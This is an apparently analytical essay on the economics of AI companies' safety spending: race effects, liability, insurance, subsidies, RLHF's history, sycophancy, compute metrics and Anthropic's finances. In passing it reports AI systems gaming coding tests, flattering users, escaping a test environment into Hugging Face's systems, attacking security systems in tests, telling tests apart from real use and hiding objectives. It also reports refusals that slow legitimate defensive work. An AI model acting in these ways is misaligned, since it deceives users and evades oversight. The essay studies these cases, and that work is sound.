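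In the safety-budget model, a race makes safety more expensive. Suppose that each dollar spent on alignment work also loses the company four dollars' worth of its lead over rivals. (Researchers call the capability, speed or money that a company gives up for safety the alignment tax.) The company then stops spending when the next dollar would save it only five dollars, instead of continuing until it would save only one. In the original example, it spends $3 billion instead of $4.6 billion, and the remaining risk is 0.5 percent, or 25 times the best level. Most of what the company loses when its lead shrinks goes to rivals and is not lost to society, so the public has little reason to want the company to protect its lead.

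### Liability, insurance, standards and subsidies

A government can make a company bear more of the harm it causes, which raises f. It can also require a certain level of s, or pay for part of it.

Stricter liability is the most direct way to raise f. If f rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the company in the example would spend $5.5 billion, and the remaining risk would fall from 0.1 to 0.04 percent. But a company worth $1,000 billion can't pay half of a $5,000 billion loss, whatever the law requires. Liability works best for harms that a company could pay for, and it is useless against a catastrophe that leaves no working courts.

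The effect of liability also depends on whether it is new. Tsoy shows that dividing existing liability between the provider and its customers changes only the fees, because the provider passes its share on. Additional liability gives both of them more reason to invest in safety, but it also makes AI less profitable and shrinks the market, which reduces the return on that investment. The first effect is larger if extra training can prevent most of the accidents.

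A government could also require companies to insure against the harm they might do. Few would buy enough cover voluntarily. For the person in Shavell's example, who has $30,000 and could owe $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on someone else. Compulsory insurance can solve this if insurers can see how careful a company is. For the company in the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $5 billion if it spent $4.6 billion on safety, but only $1 billion if it spent $6.2 billion. Spending another $1.6 billion on safety would save it $4 billion in premiums, so it would choose the level of safety spending that is best for everyone.

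Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to be safe if insurers can't see how careful it is. A fully insured company whose premium doesn't depend on its conduct has no financial reason to spend anything on safety. Shavell (2004), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, concludes that requiring companies to own a minimum amount of assets may then be better than requiring insurance, though it can shut out small companies whose activities would be worthwhile. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed ways of checking security that would have let insurers reduce the risk as well as price it, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*.

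Insurers may also lack the money. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its planned share sale that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning is not an independent estimate of what insurers can pay, but it is plausible. The owners of all American nuclear reactors would together contribute about $16 billion after an accident, and the disaster in the example would cost more than 300 times that. Compulsory insurance could help much more with harms of the size a company like Character.AI might cause.

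Minimum standards set s directly, so they can work however low f is. If a regulator required the company to spend $6.2 billion and spend it well, it wouldn't matter that the company couldn't pay for a disaster. In the Bank of Canada's model, a minimum standard works as well as making firms pay for their clients' losses. A standard that applies to everyone also helps in a race, because a company that obeys it doesn't fall behind. Bueno de Mesquita gives this as a reason some AI companies may want regulation.

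But the regulator has to know what to require. In Tsoy's model, a standard below what firms already do has no effect, while one that is too strict makes firms stop using AI or drives the provider out of the market. He notes that Laufer and colleagues, who modelled one provider and one firm, found that weak regulation could even reduce safety. A company can also spend the required amount on work that achieves little, as banks may have done when the law made them appoint chief risk officers. Requiring test results instead of spending would avoid that problem, but the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous model might pass. The report adds that most AI risk management is still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

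A subsidy lowers the price of safety instead of raising the cost of harm. If the government paid 80 percent of the bill, the company would choose to buy $6.2 billion of safety, compared with $4.6 billion without the subsidy. Taxpayers would pay about $5 billion for an additional $1.6 billion of safety. Subsidising only the additional spending would be cheaper, but the government would have to know how much the company would have spent without help. Companies could also relabel ordinary product work as safety to claim the subsidy.

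Cost alone isn't a strong objection if the risk is real. Jones calculates that, if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. In Tsoy's model, a subsidy could correct the provider's tendency to invest too little, and taxes on the companies that benefit could pay for part of the subsidy.

The money would have to go only to safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but makes it safer only when there are few enough firms. In a crowded race, general support for AI companies could therefore increase the danger. They suggest that reducing the number of competitors, or having a cautious public project join the race, might help. Fewer companies could, however, mean higher prices and more power for those that remain.

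A company can also try to slow the race on its own. In one model, if a firm credibly commits to move more slowly and spend more on safety, its rivals slow down too, and every firm can end up better off. But rivals will respond only if they believe the commitment, and a company can abandon a voluntary promise as soon as it starts to fall behind.

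## Which alignment work AI companies pay for

An AI company has strong commercial reasons to do some alignment work and very weak ones to do the rest. The difference depends mostly on whether the work benefits the company's customers and whether they can see that it does.

| Alignment work | Who benefits | What buyers notice |
|---|---|---|
| Making models follow instructions and report results honestly | Mostly customers | Failures in their own work, often within hours |
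| Preventing misuse, such as help with cyberattacks | Mostly third parties | Refusals and delays, but not the attacks prevented |
| Detecting hidden goals and preparing for systems that people can't check | Everyone, mostly in future | Almost nothing today |

Programmers often ask an AI agent to fix code so that it passes a set of tests. The agent can cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Users complained when Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this. When the company launched its Claude 4 models in May 2025, it advertised that they were 65 percent less likely to take such shortcuts, presumably because it expected buyers to care. The commercial incentive to reduce cheating depends on how well customers check the work, however, and an invented figure in a long report may go unnoticed for months.

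Preventing misuse can make a product worse for paying customers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for Astra, a model that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them. In tests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. This mostly protects outsiders such as hospitals and banks, and OpenAI warned that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. The company still gains something from preventing misuse, because a major attack using its model could bring lawsuits and new regulation.

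Work on detecting hidden goals is even harder to sell. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find out what it was. Three succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only talk to the model, without access to its internal workings or training data. Customers can also only talk to the model, so they can't tell whether it would pass such an audit, and a company that pays for one can't easily charge more.

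OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) is an example of preparing for AI systems that people can't check, and no product on sale that year depended on its results. It used a weak model to supervise a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising machines that know more than they do.

### How human-feedback training became the product

The best argument that companies will fund alignment work is that they have already built an industry on some of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down precisely. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A program learned to predict the answers, and the robot was trained to get a high predicted score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons,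 which a person made in less than an hour.

Five years later, OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that often continued a user's text instead of doing what the user asked. For *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had about 40 contractors write example answers and rank the system's attempts. People preferred the resulting model's answers to the original GPT-3's about 85 percent of the time. They even preferred answers from a version with less than a hundredth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training).

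This additional training took less than 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The new model did worse on some standard language tests, an effect known as an alignment tax, but the researchers removed much of it by mixing in some of the original training material. OpenAI made the new models the default for its customers in January 2022 and trained ChatGPT in a similar way before releasing it that November.

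Human-feedback training therefore had a large private return, but it is a very favourable example. Customers could see the benefit in the first answer they read, and the method cost little. People remember it because it became a product, and they are less likely to cite alignment research that never made money. Its commercial benefit was hard to see in 2017, when researchers were using it to teach robots to do backflips. A company that funded only research with an obvious market might not have paid for it.

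### When users prefer the worse answer

Human feedback rewards whatever people approve of, which isn't always good for them. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025). (Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.)

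The update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its main training signal, which had limited flattery. Before the release, the company ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, so it relied on the users' reactions and released the update.

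The A/B test probably measured users' reactions correctly. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that people who tried this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. That is a good result for a company selling subscriptions. The test couldn't show whether the model had persuaded someone to leave a job or stop taking a medicine.

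OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, add evaluations of sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates early. If OpenAI keeps these promises, it will sometimes reject a version that users prefer, which is a safety investment.

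Making a model less sycophantic may displease customers. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent in the company's tests. So many users objected that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. They may have missed other things about it, such as its writing style, but experiments also suggest that people like sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that people rated flattering answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

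Customers punished the April update only because its flattery was so blatant that people shared examples and mocked them. A model that agreed with its users slightly too often would probably have passed the same A/B test and stayed on the market. Commercial pressure therefore seems to limit sycophancy only once it becomes embarrassing, and that point may well be above the level that is best for users.

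### What the spending figures measure

Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work took about 6 percent of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In September 2026, the company proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee AI agents and how they divide their computing power.

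That is a share of research computing, not of all the company's computing power. If research took half of the total and serving customers took the rest, safety research would get 3 percent of the total. A single week can also be unrepresentative. If safety uses 6 units out of 100 and the company starts a training run that needs another 50, safety's share falls to 4 percent even though it still uses 6 units.

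Anthropic also pointed out that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A company could therefore have a fairly large safety staff even if safety gets a small share of its computing power. If 15 percent of its researchers worked on safety and each used a third as much computing power as the others, safety would get 5.6 percent of the total.

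Computing power is still worth measuring because outsiders may be able to check it. Anthropic called it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every job run on their chips and classify it as capabilities work or something else. They argue that a basic version would fail if companies had a strong reason to cheat, but that better auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percentage points, the error could be as large as Anthropic's entire safety share.

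OpenAI's best-known figure measures the computing overhead of monitoring its models. In August 2026 the company introduced more extensive monitoring during training and testing, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described as an additional 20 percent computing burden on parts of training. More precisely, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the inference computing being monitored, where inference means running a model to produce output. If the monitored work were a tenth of all OpenAI's computing, monitoring would add 2 percent to the total. So the figure does not show that OpenAI spends three times as much on safety as Anthropic.

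The 20 percent is still a cost to OpenAI, which said it would not bill customers for it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). Preventing misuse has had similar costs. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that filters to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons increased the computing needed to answer customers by 23.7 percent. Companies have a strong incentive to make such safeguards cheaper, so a lower figure next year would not necessarily mean less safety.

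An older promise shows why it is important to say what a percentage covers. In July 2023, OpenAI created a Superalignment team to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured, spread over four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that amount. OpenAI later told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Under that definition, OpenAI could count work that customers wanted anyway. The research with the least commercial value got less than its leaders had expected.

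### Papers, staff and outside money

Outsiders can count safety papers from public sources. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and used an AI model to classify each as safety or not from its title. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

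This is weak evidence that Anthropic has cut its safety research. The product side of the company may have started to publish more, a possibility noted in the analysis. The method also counts a short post the same as a year's research, and it rounds each title's probability of being about safety to 0 or 1. Ten papers that each had a 40 percent chance of being about safety would count as zero safety papers, although the expected number is four. Companies also have good reasons to keep some safety work secret, especially the details of how they catch people trying to misuse their models.

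The topics of the papers may be more informative than their number. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers from the same three companies by approach and considered the commercial incentive for each. They expected companies to have little reason to pursue three neglected areas: deliberately creating misaligned models to study, making interactions among many AI systems safe, and designing systems to be safe from the start. Anthropic has since published several studies of the first kind, including the hidden-objective audit. So companies do pay for some work without an obvious market, perhaps because their staff care about it, it attracts good researchers, or they expect to need it soon.

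Headcount estimates suggest that the field is small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the number of technical safety researchers at about 600, including those at universities and non-profits. Both estimates depend on who is counted as a safety worker. One company might classify an engineer who spends half her time stopping a chatbot from inventing facts as a safety researcher, while another might classify her as a product engineer.

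Headcounts also leave out the growing share of research that AI does. IT之家 reported that Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Each week, Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 100,000 records of AI agents' activity for further checks, and people reviewed only the 50 or so most urgent. So a company could greatly expand its monitoring without hiring anyone.

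Governments and foundations also pay for safety research. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025. That July, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million (about $20 million) fund whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon. Adding up such announcements can count the same money twice, because companies and foundations contribute to government funds. The announcements also don't show how much money has reached researchers.

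These are small amounts for an AI company. Outside experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing power to investigate one security incident in the summer of 2026. The upper estimate equals three-quarters of the Alignment Project's original fund.

### What the Hugging Face breach changed

That incident began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models got out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI later said that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the breach. Tests of dangerous abilities often require switching off some safeguards, so running this one without them doesn't prove negligence. But OpenAI also hadn't been monitoring all of the internal work in which its models used tools.

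OpenAI's response was fast and expensive. OpenAI says it immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then approved each type of work separately. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and its largest planned run remained on hold until 28 August. It also made monitoring compulsory for all reinforcement learning and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools.

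The breach wasn't the only cause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Astra had no part in the breach, and according to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But the first restrictions came before the result on Astra, which suggests that the breach caused at least those. Nobody can separate the breach's effect on the later restrictions from that of a more dangerous model.

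The delays lasted weeks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released Astra on 3 September, which was 16 days after it had publicly described the pause. Even a few weeks is a large concession when a rival can release a better model at any time, and OpenAI complained of "great cost and delays" to its research.

Most of the changes addressed the type of failure that had just happened. OpenAI isolated its research systems better, monitored its models more closely and trained them harder to respect restrictions. It also built a test based on the breach. The test gives a model a very difficult task and a chance to cheat by attacking the security systems around it. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs, while OpenAI found that Astra never did. This is a substantial improvement, but a model that recognised the test would also have passed,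 so the result is much better evidence about careless rule-breaking than about hidden goals.

The breach also gave OpenAI a stronger commercial reason to keep its models inside their test environments. Before July, this work mostly protected outsiders, and no customer would have asked about it. Afterwards, any large customer could reasonably ask whether OpenAI's agents might break into its systems. Buyers can see the value of safety work after an incident, but only if someone notices the incident and can trace it to a company.

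It had less effect on OpenAI's rivals. Anthropic said in August that it saw no need to slow down, according to Constantin. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, Wheatley reported. These positions are compatible, since a company may think everyone should slow down but expect to gain little by doing so alone.

### What competition changed at Anthropic

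Anthropic had already used that reasoning to weaken a promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks introduced in September 2023, originally committed the company to pause development if a model reached certain capability levels before adequate safeguards were ready. The company hoped this would start a "race to the top", in which developers copied each other's safety policies. To some extent they did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and 11 companies, including those two, had done so by early 2026, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

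In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. In a statement quoted by Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

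The safety commitments Anthropic kept and those it gave up are consistent with the idea that cost matters. It kept its existing filters and security measures against people seeking to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to introduce these on its own "at reasonable costs", but might not be able to do the same for the next level of safeguards. It now treats protecting its models from theft by a hostile state only as a recommendation for the whole industry. It will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. Its safety spending may therefore rise when a rival's does, but the company promises much less if rivals do nothing.

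Williams and Freund think the old promise was weaker than it looked. An escape clause already allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if competitors didn't have similar ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because that could trigger expensive requirements. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise that the company would break. But they note that Anthropic did not commit a minimum number of staff or amount of money to its safety goals, though it could have.

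Many outside observers were harsher. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety but nothing that would interfere much with its business. The evidence doesn't fully support that view, because a company that cared only about preventing a catastrophe might also refuse to pause alone if it believed less careful rivals would take the lead. But whatever Anthropic's motive, the change shows that its most expensive promises depended on what competitors did.

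The policy still covers work with little visible benefit to customers. Anthropic plans to assess Claude's behaviour regularly, including by examining the model's internal workings and testing whether the company's own audits can find problems. These plans are public goals rather than firm commitments, so they would be easier to cut in a bad year than the filters.

### Does outside money replace company money?

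If companies will pay for commercially useful safety work anyway, donors and governments might achieve nothing by paying for it first. Economists call this crowding out, and in the previous section's model it is complete. The company in that model chose to spend $4.6 billion on safety. If a foundation pays for $1 billion of exactly the same work, the company's best total is still $4.6 billion, so it cuts its own spending to $3.6 billion. Safety doesn't improve, and the foundation has in effect given the company $1 billion.

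To reach the socially best level of $6.2 billion this way, a foundation would have to pay for all of it, because the company would spend nothing. Of that money, $4.6 billion would only replace what the company would otherwise have spent. If the foundation paid only for work that the company would never do, its money would not replace any company spending. The argument is therefore a reason not to fund better instruction-following, but only a weak reason not to fund research on hidden goals.

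The concern that outside research crowds out a company's own safety spending is weaker than it looks, even for useful work, because research can also make safety cheaper. In the model, the company spends $4.6 billion on safety, which leaves a 0.1 percent chance of disaster. If outside research made each dollar of safety spending twice as effective, the company would cut its budget to about $2.6 billion, but the remaining risk would halve to 0.05 percent. The budget cut alone would make it look as if outside research had crowded out the company's spending and done harm.

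Better safety methods can make a company spend more on safety. In the model, the company spent nothing when safety spending was a hundred times less effective, which left the risk at 10 percent. If research then made that spending ten times more effective, the company would spend $23 billion and the risk would fall to 1 percent. Outside money may therefore be most valuable where companies spend nothing because no method they could buy works well enough.

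Evidence from other fields is mixed on whether public research money replaces or encourages private research. David, Hall and Toole's review *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000) found that about a third of the studies reported that public money replaced private money overall. *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) found that an extra $10 million in US government grants for medical research led to 2.7 more patents by private companies. But drug companies can patent what they build on public research, while an AI company can't easily charge customers for having found no hidden goals in its model.

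Human-feedback training doesn't fit neatly with either side's view. OpenAI was a donor-funded non-profit when its researchers helped develop the method, which later became extremely valuable to companies. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) argued that the method had mattered little to early commercial products, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. If so, companies would have managed without it for a while, and donors mostly brought forward work that someone would eventually have paid for. That may still have been worthwhile, since later alignment research builds on the method. But donors get much less for their money today if they fund an improvement that every AI company is already trying to sell.

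Outside funding also changes who can use the results. A company that finds a cheaper way to monitor its agents may keep it secret to stay ahead, whereas a foundation can require the researchers it funds to publish. Even if a grant replaces a company's own spending dollar for dollar, publication may make that company's competitors safer.

A harsher version of the argument is that outside safety work can backfire by preventing small, visible accidents. The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to restrict its models and probably to spend more on safety. If outsiders had helped prevent it, some of that spending might have come later, when an escape could have done more damage. This is possible, but OpenAI had a second reason to act once it had tested Astra, and nobody can choose how bad the next accident will be. The spending that follows an accident also goes toward the kind of failure it revealed.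 If a model acted on a hidden goal only once people could no longer stop it, no small accident would happen beforehand to persuade a company to pay for prevention.

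## Anthropic as a test of whether safety sells

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. The company had a safety team before it had a product. In Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026), a spokesperson describes the aim as a "race to the top". Anthropic wants its success to prove that a careful developer can also do well in business, and wants its rivals to start competing over safety.

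Anthropic's success shows that a company can invest in safety and do well commercially. It doesn't show that the safety investment caused the success, because Anthropic might have grown just as fast with less of it. Rivals have a commercial reason to copy that investment only if customers are paying for safety.

### Revenue, flotation and share price

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The quarterly figures below come from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026), which covers the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale as the company amended it on 2 November. (The first-quarter figures are the first half minus the second quarter.)

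| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Growth on previous quarter | Operating profit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 4.7 | | −1.7 |
| April to June | 11.6 | 144% | 1.0 |
| July to September | 17.0 | 47% | −0.6 |

Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but most of it was an accounting charge. The company had issued notes that convert into shares, and it had to record a loss as the notes rose in value along with the company. The small operating loss in the third quarter is a better measure of the business. Anthropic attributed it mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations.

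Anthropic floated on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, but the company sold about 980 million shares at $83. That raised roughly $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a flotation (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97 that day. Bhuiyan valued the company at $1.3 trillion (*Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, 2026), while Nolan valued it at $1.76 trillion, probably because they counted different shares.

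The price has swung widely since then. It fell to $73.85 the following week and closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December it reached a record $124.17 but was down to $114.44 17 minutes after trading opened, according to the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

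A few weeks of prices this volatile are no evidence about whether safety pays. The record price was 68 percent above the previous week's low, and Anthropic's safety work can't have become 68 percent more valuable in that time. Some of the demand for the shares also has nothing to do with how the company behaves. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100 index on 21 December, according to 第一财经's *Anthropic股价连续7个交易日上涨 盘中创上市新高* (2026), so funds that track the index will have to buy the shares whatever their managers think of the company.

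### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people it affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the original prospectus from October, defines that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters put to shareholders.

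Investors therefore knew that the company might give up profit for safety, and they still paid more than it had first proposed. They may have liked the arrangement, or they may have expected it to cost them very little. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), gives some support to the second explanation. He thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger of advanced AI and how much Anthropic would pay to reduce it, and he infers that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. If Anthropic's managers had expected investors to pay extra for expensive safety work, they would probably have written more about its cost.

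Anthropic told investors that its emphasis on safety may attract business customers, but that delaying models or limiting who can use them could slow it down relative to its rivals. Like the prospectus's warning about insurance, these statements are weak evidence of how large the effects are, but the cost of delaying or limiting models can at least be roughly estimated.

### What a month's delay could cost

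Anthropic reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of its revenue in the third quarter. That is about $4.5 billion a month (0.8 × 17.0 / 3), which is roughly the most Anthropic could lose in sales if safety tests delayed its new models by a month.

The actual loss would almost certainly be smaller. The calculation assumes that every recent model disappears from sale, whereas a delay normally affects one model that customers have never used. It also assumes that customers buy nothing instead, but most would keep using the previous model. If two-thirds of the spending continued, the loss would fall to $1.5 billion. Some of the lost spending would return when the new model arrived. Anthropic would also save money on computing, at least on what it rents at short notice.

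The US government came close to testing this in June 2026. Shortly after Anthropic released Fable 5, its most capable public model, the government ordered it to suspend access to Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for everyone, as Thompson explains in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026). Its other models stayed on sale. Growth slowed in the next quarter, but most customers had barely started to use Fable 5, so the order can't have removed much existing revenue.

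The $4.5 billion covers only the month of the delay, but the damage could last longer. Revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, or about 14 percent a month. If the delay put the whole business a month behind, revenue would be 12 percent lower for as long as the lag lasted. That is $2 billion in a quarter like the third, so the total would exceed $4.5 billion after three such quarters. A customer that switched to a rival during the delay might also never return.

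For a company worth $1.3 trillion, a delay that costs $4.5 billion breaks even if it cuts about a third of a percentage point from the chance of a disaster that would destroy the company. If the total harm, including the company's loss, would be five times as large, the delay breaks even for society at a reduction of about 0.07 points. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to delay a model that its tests show to be clearly dangerous, but not one that is only slightly riskier than it should be. Its managers would also have to estimate a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point, which nobody knows how to do.

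### Other reasons for Anthropic's growth

The most obvious explanation for Anthropic's success that doesn't involve safety is that it sells a very good programming tool. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, credits Claude Code and puts its share of the market for AI coding tools in large companies at 54 percent. Customers have built it into the systems they use to test and release software, so they can't easily replace it even when a rival's model scores better.

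Anthropic also concentrated on businesses, which spend far more than individuals. By the end of September, more than 1,900 customers had each spent over $1 million in the previous year, and about 250 had spent over $10 million. According to Rijo, Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent, meaning existing customers were spending around nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold over a year, so if the two figures are comparable, roughly three-quarters of third-quarter revenue came from customers Anthropic already had in 2025.

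This matters because a reputation for safety should mainly affect which supplier a company chooses. A bank's lawyers may well prefer Anthropic when the bank signs its first contract. But if the bank spends nine times as much a year later, it is probably because its programmers find the product useful. Trust could still contribute, since a company that trusts an AI agent will give it more to do, but that mostly means trusting that the agent won't make damaging mistakes.

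Computing power also limits growth, because a company can't sell more answers than its chips can produce. Anthropic paid heavily for extra capacity in the third quarter and has promised to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. A rival with an equally good model but fewer chips would have grown more slowly, however safe it was.

Talent is harder to classify. Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many of them would probably not have joined an ordinary technology company. If its commitment to safety attracted the people who later built Claude Code, then safety raised profit through hiring, and controlling for staff quality would hide this effect. But a commitment can attract staff without customers noticing it, and the benefit shrinks if several companies make the same commitment and compete for the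 same people.

The timing of Anthropic's growth doesn't suggest that safety was the main cause. Anthropic has emphasised safety since 2021, but its annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was only $4 billion in July 2025. It passed $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. A constant emphasis on safety can't by itself explain a sudden rise near the end of that period, although safety may have become more valuable once businesses started letting AI agents work on their code unsupervised. Growth was also fastest in the quarter after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, so customers evidently weren't buying because of that promise.

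Growth then slowed in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes mostly to the products. He writes that customers disliked several of Anthropic's models, while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's reputation for safety changed little over those three months, but the quality of its models relative to others did change, and sales seem to have followed quality. Price cuts and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). If many buyers were willing to pay extra for safety and saw Anthropic as the only company offering it, Anthropic should have had less need to compete on price.

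Reverse causation, with profit paying for safety, explains less here than for factories. Anthropic employed safety researchers before it had any revenue, so profit can't have paid for the first of them. It dropped the promise to pause when it was richer than ever, the opposite of what one would expect if spare money bought safety. Still, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Without that kind of money, it could hardly afford even the 6 percent of its research computing that it says went to safety in one week of July.

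Surveys of buyers could help separate these causes, but only if they forced people to choose, because nearly every manager will say safety is important if asked. A survey could offer two systems that do the job equally well, one of which has passed an independent safety audit and costs 5 percent more, and then vary the price and quality. If half of the buyers pick the audited system at 5 percent extra but hardly any do at 20 percent, researchers know roughly what the audit is worth to them.

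The survey would also have to define safety. To a company's head of security, a safe AI system is one that doesn't leak customer records or delete a database. If buyers rank that kind of safety above price, AI companies have a reason to prevent such failures, but the survey wouldn't show whether the same buyers would pay to find out if a model has hidden goals.

### Comparing Anthropic with its rivals

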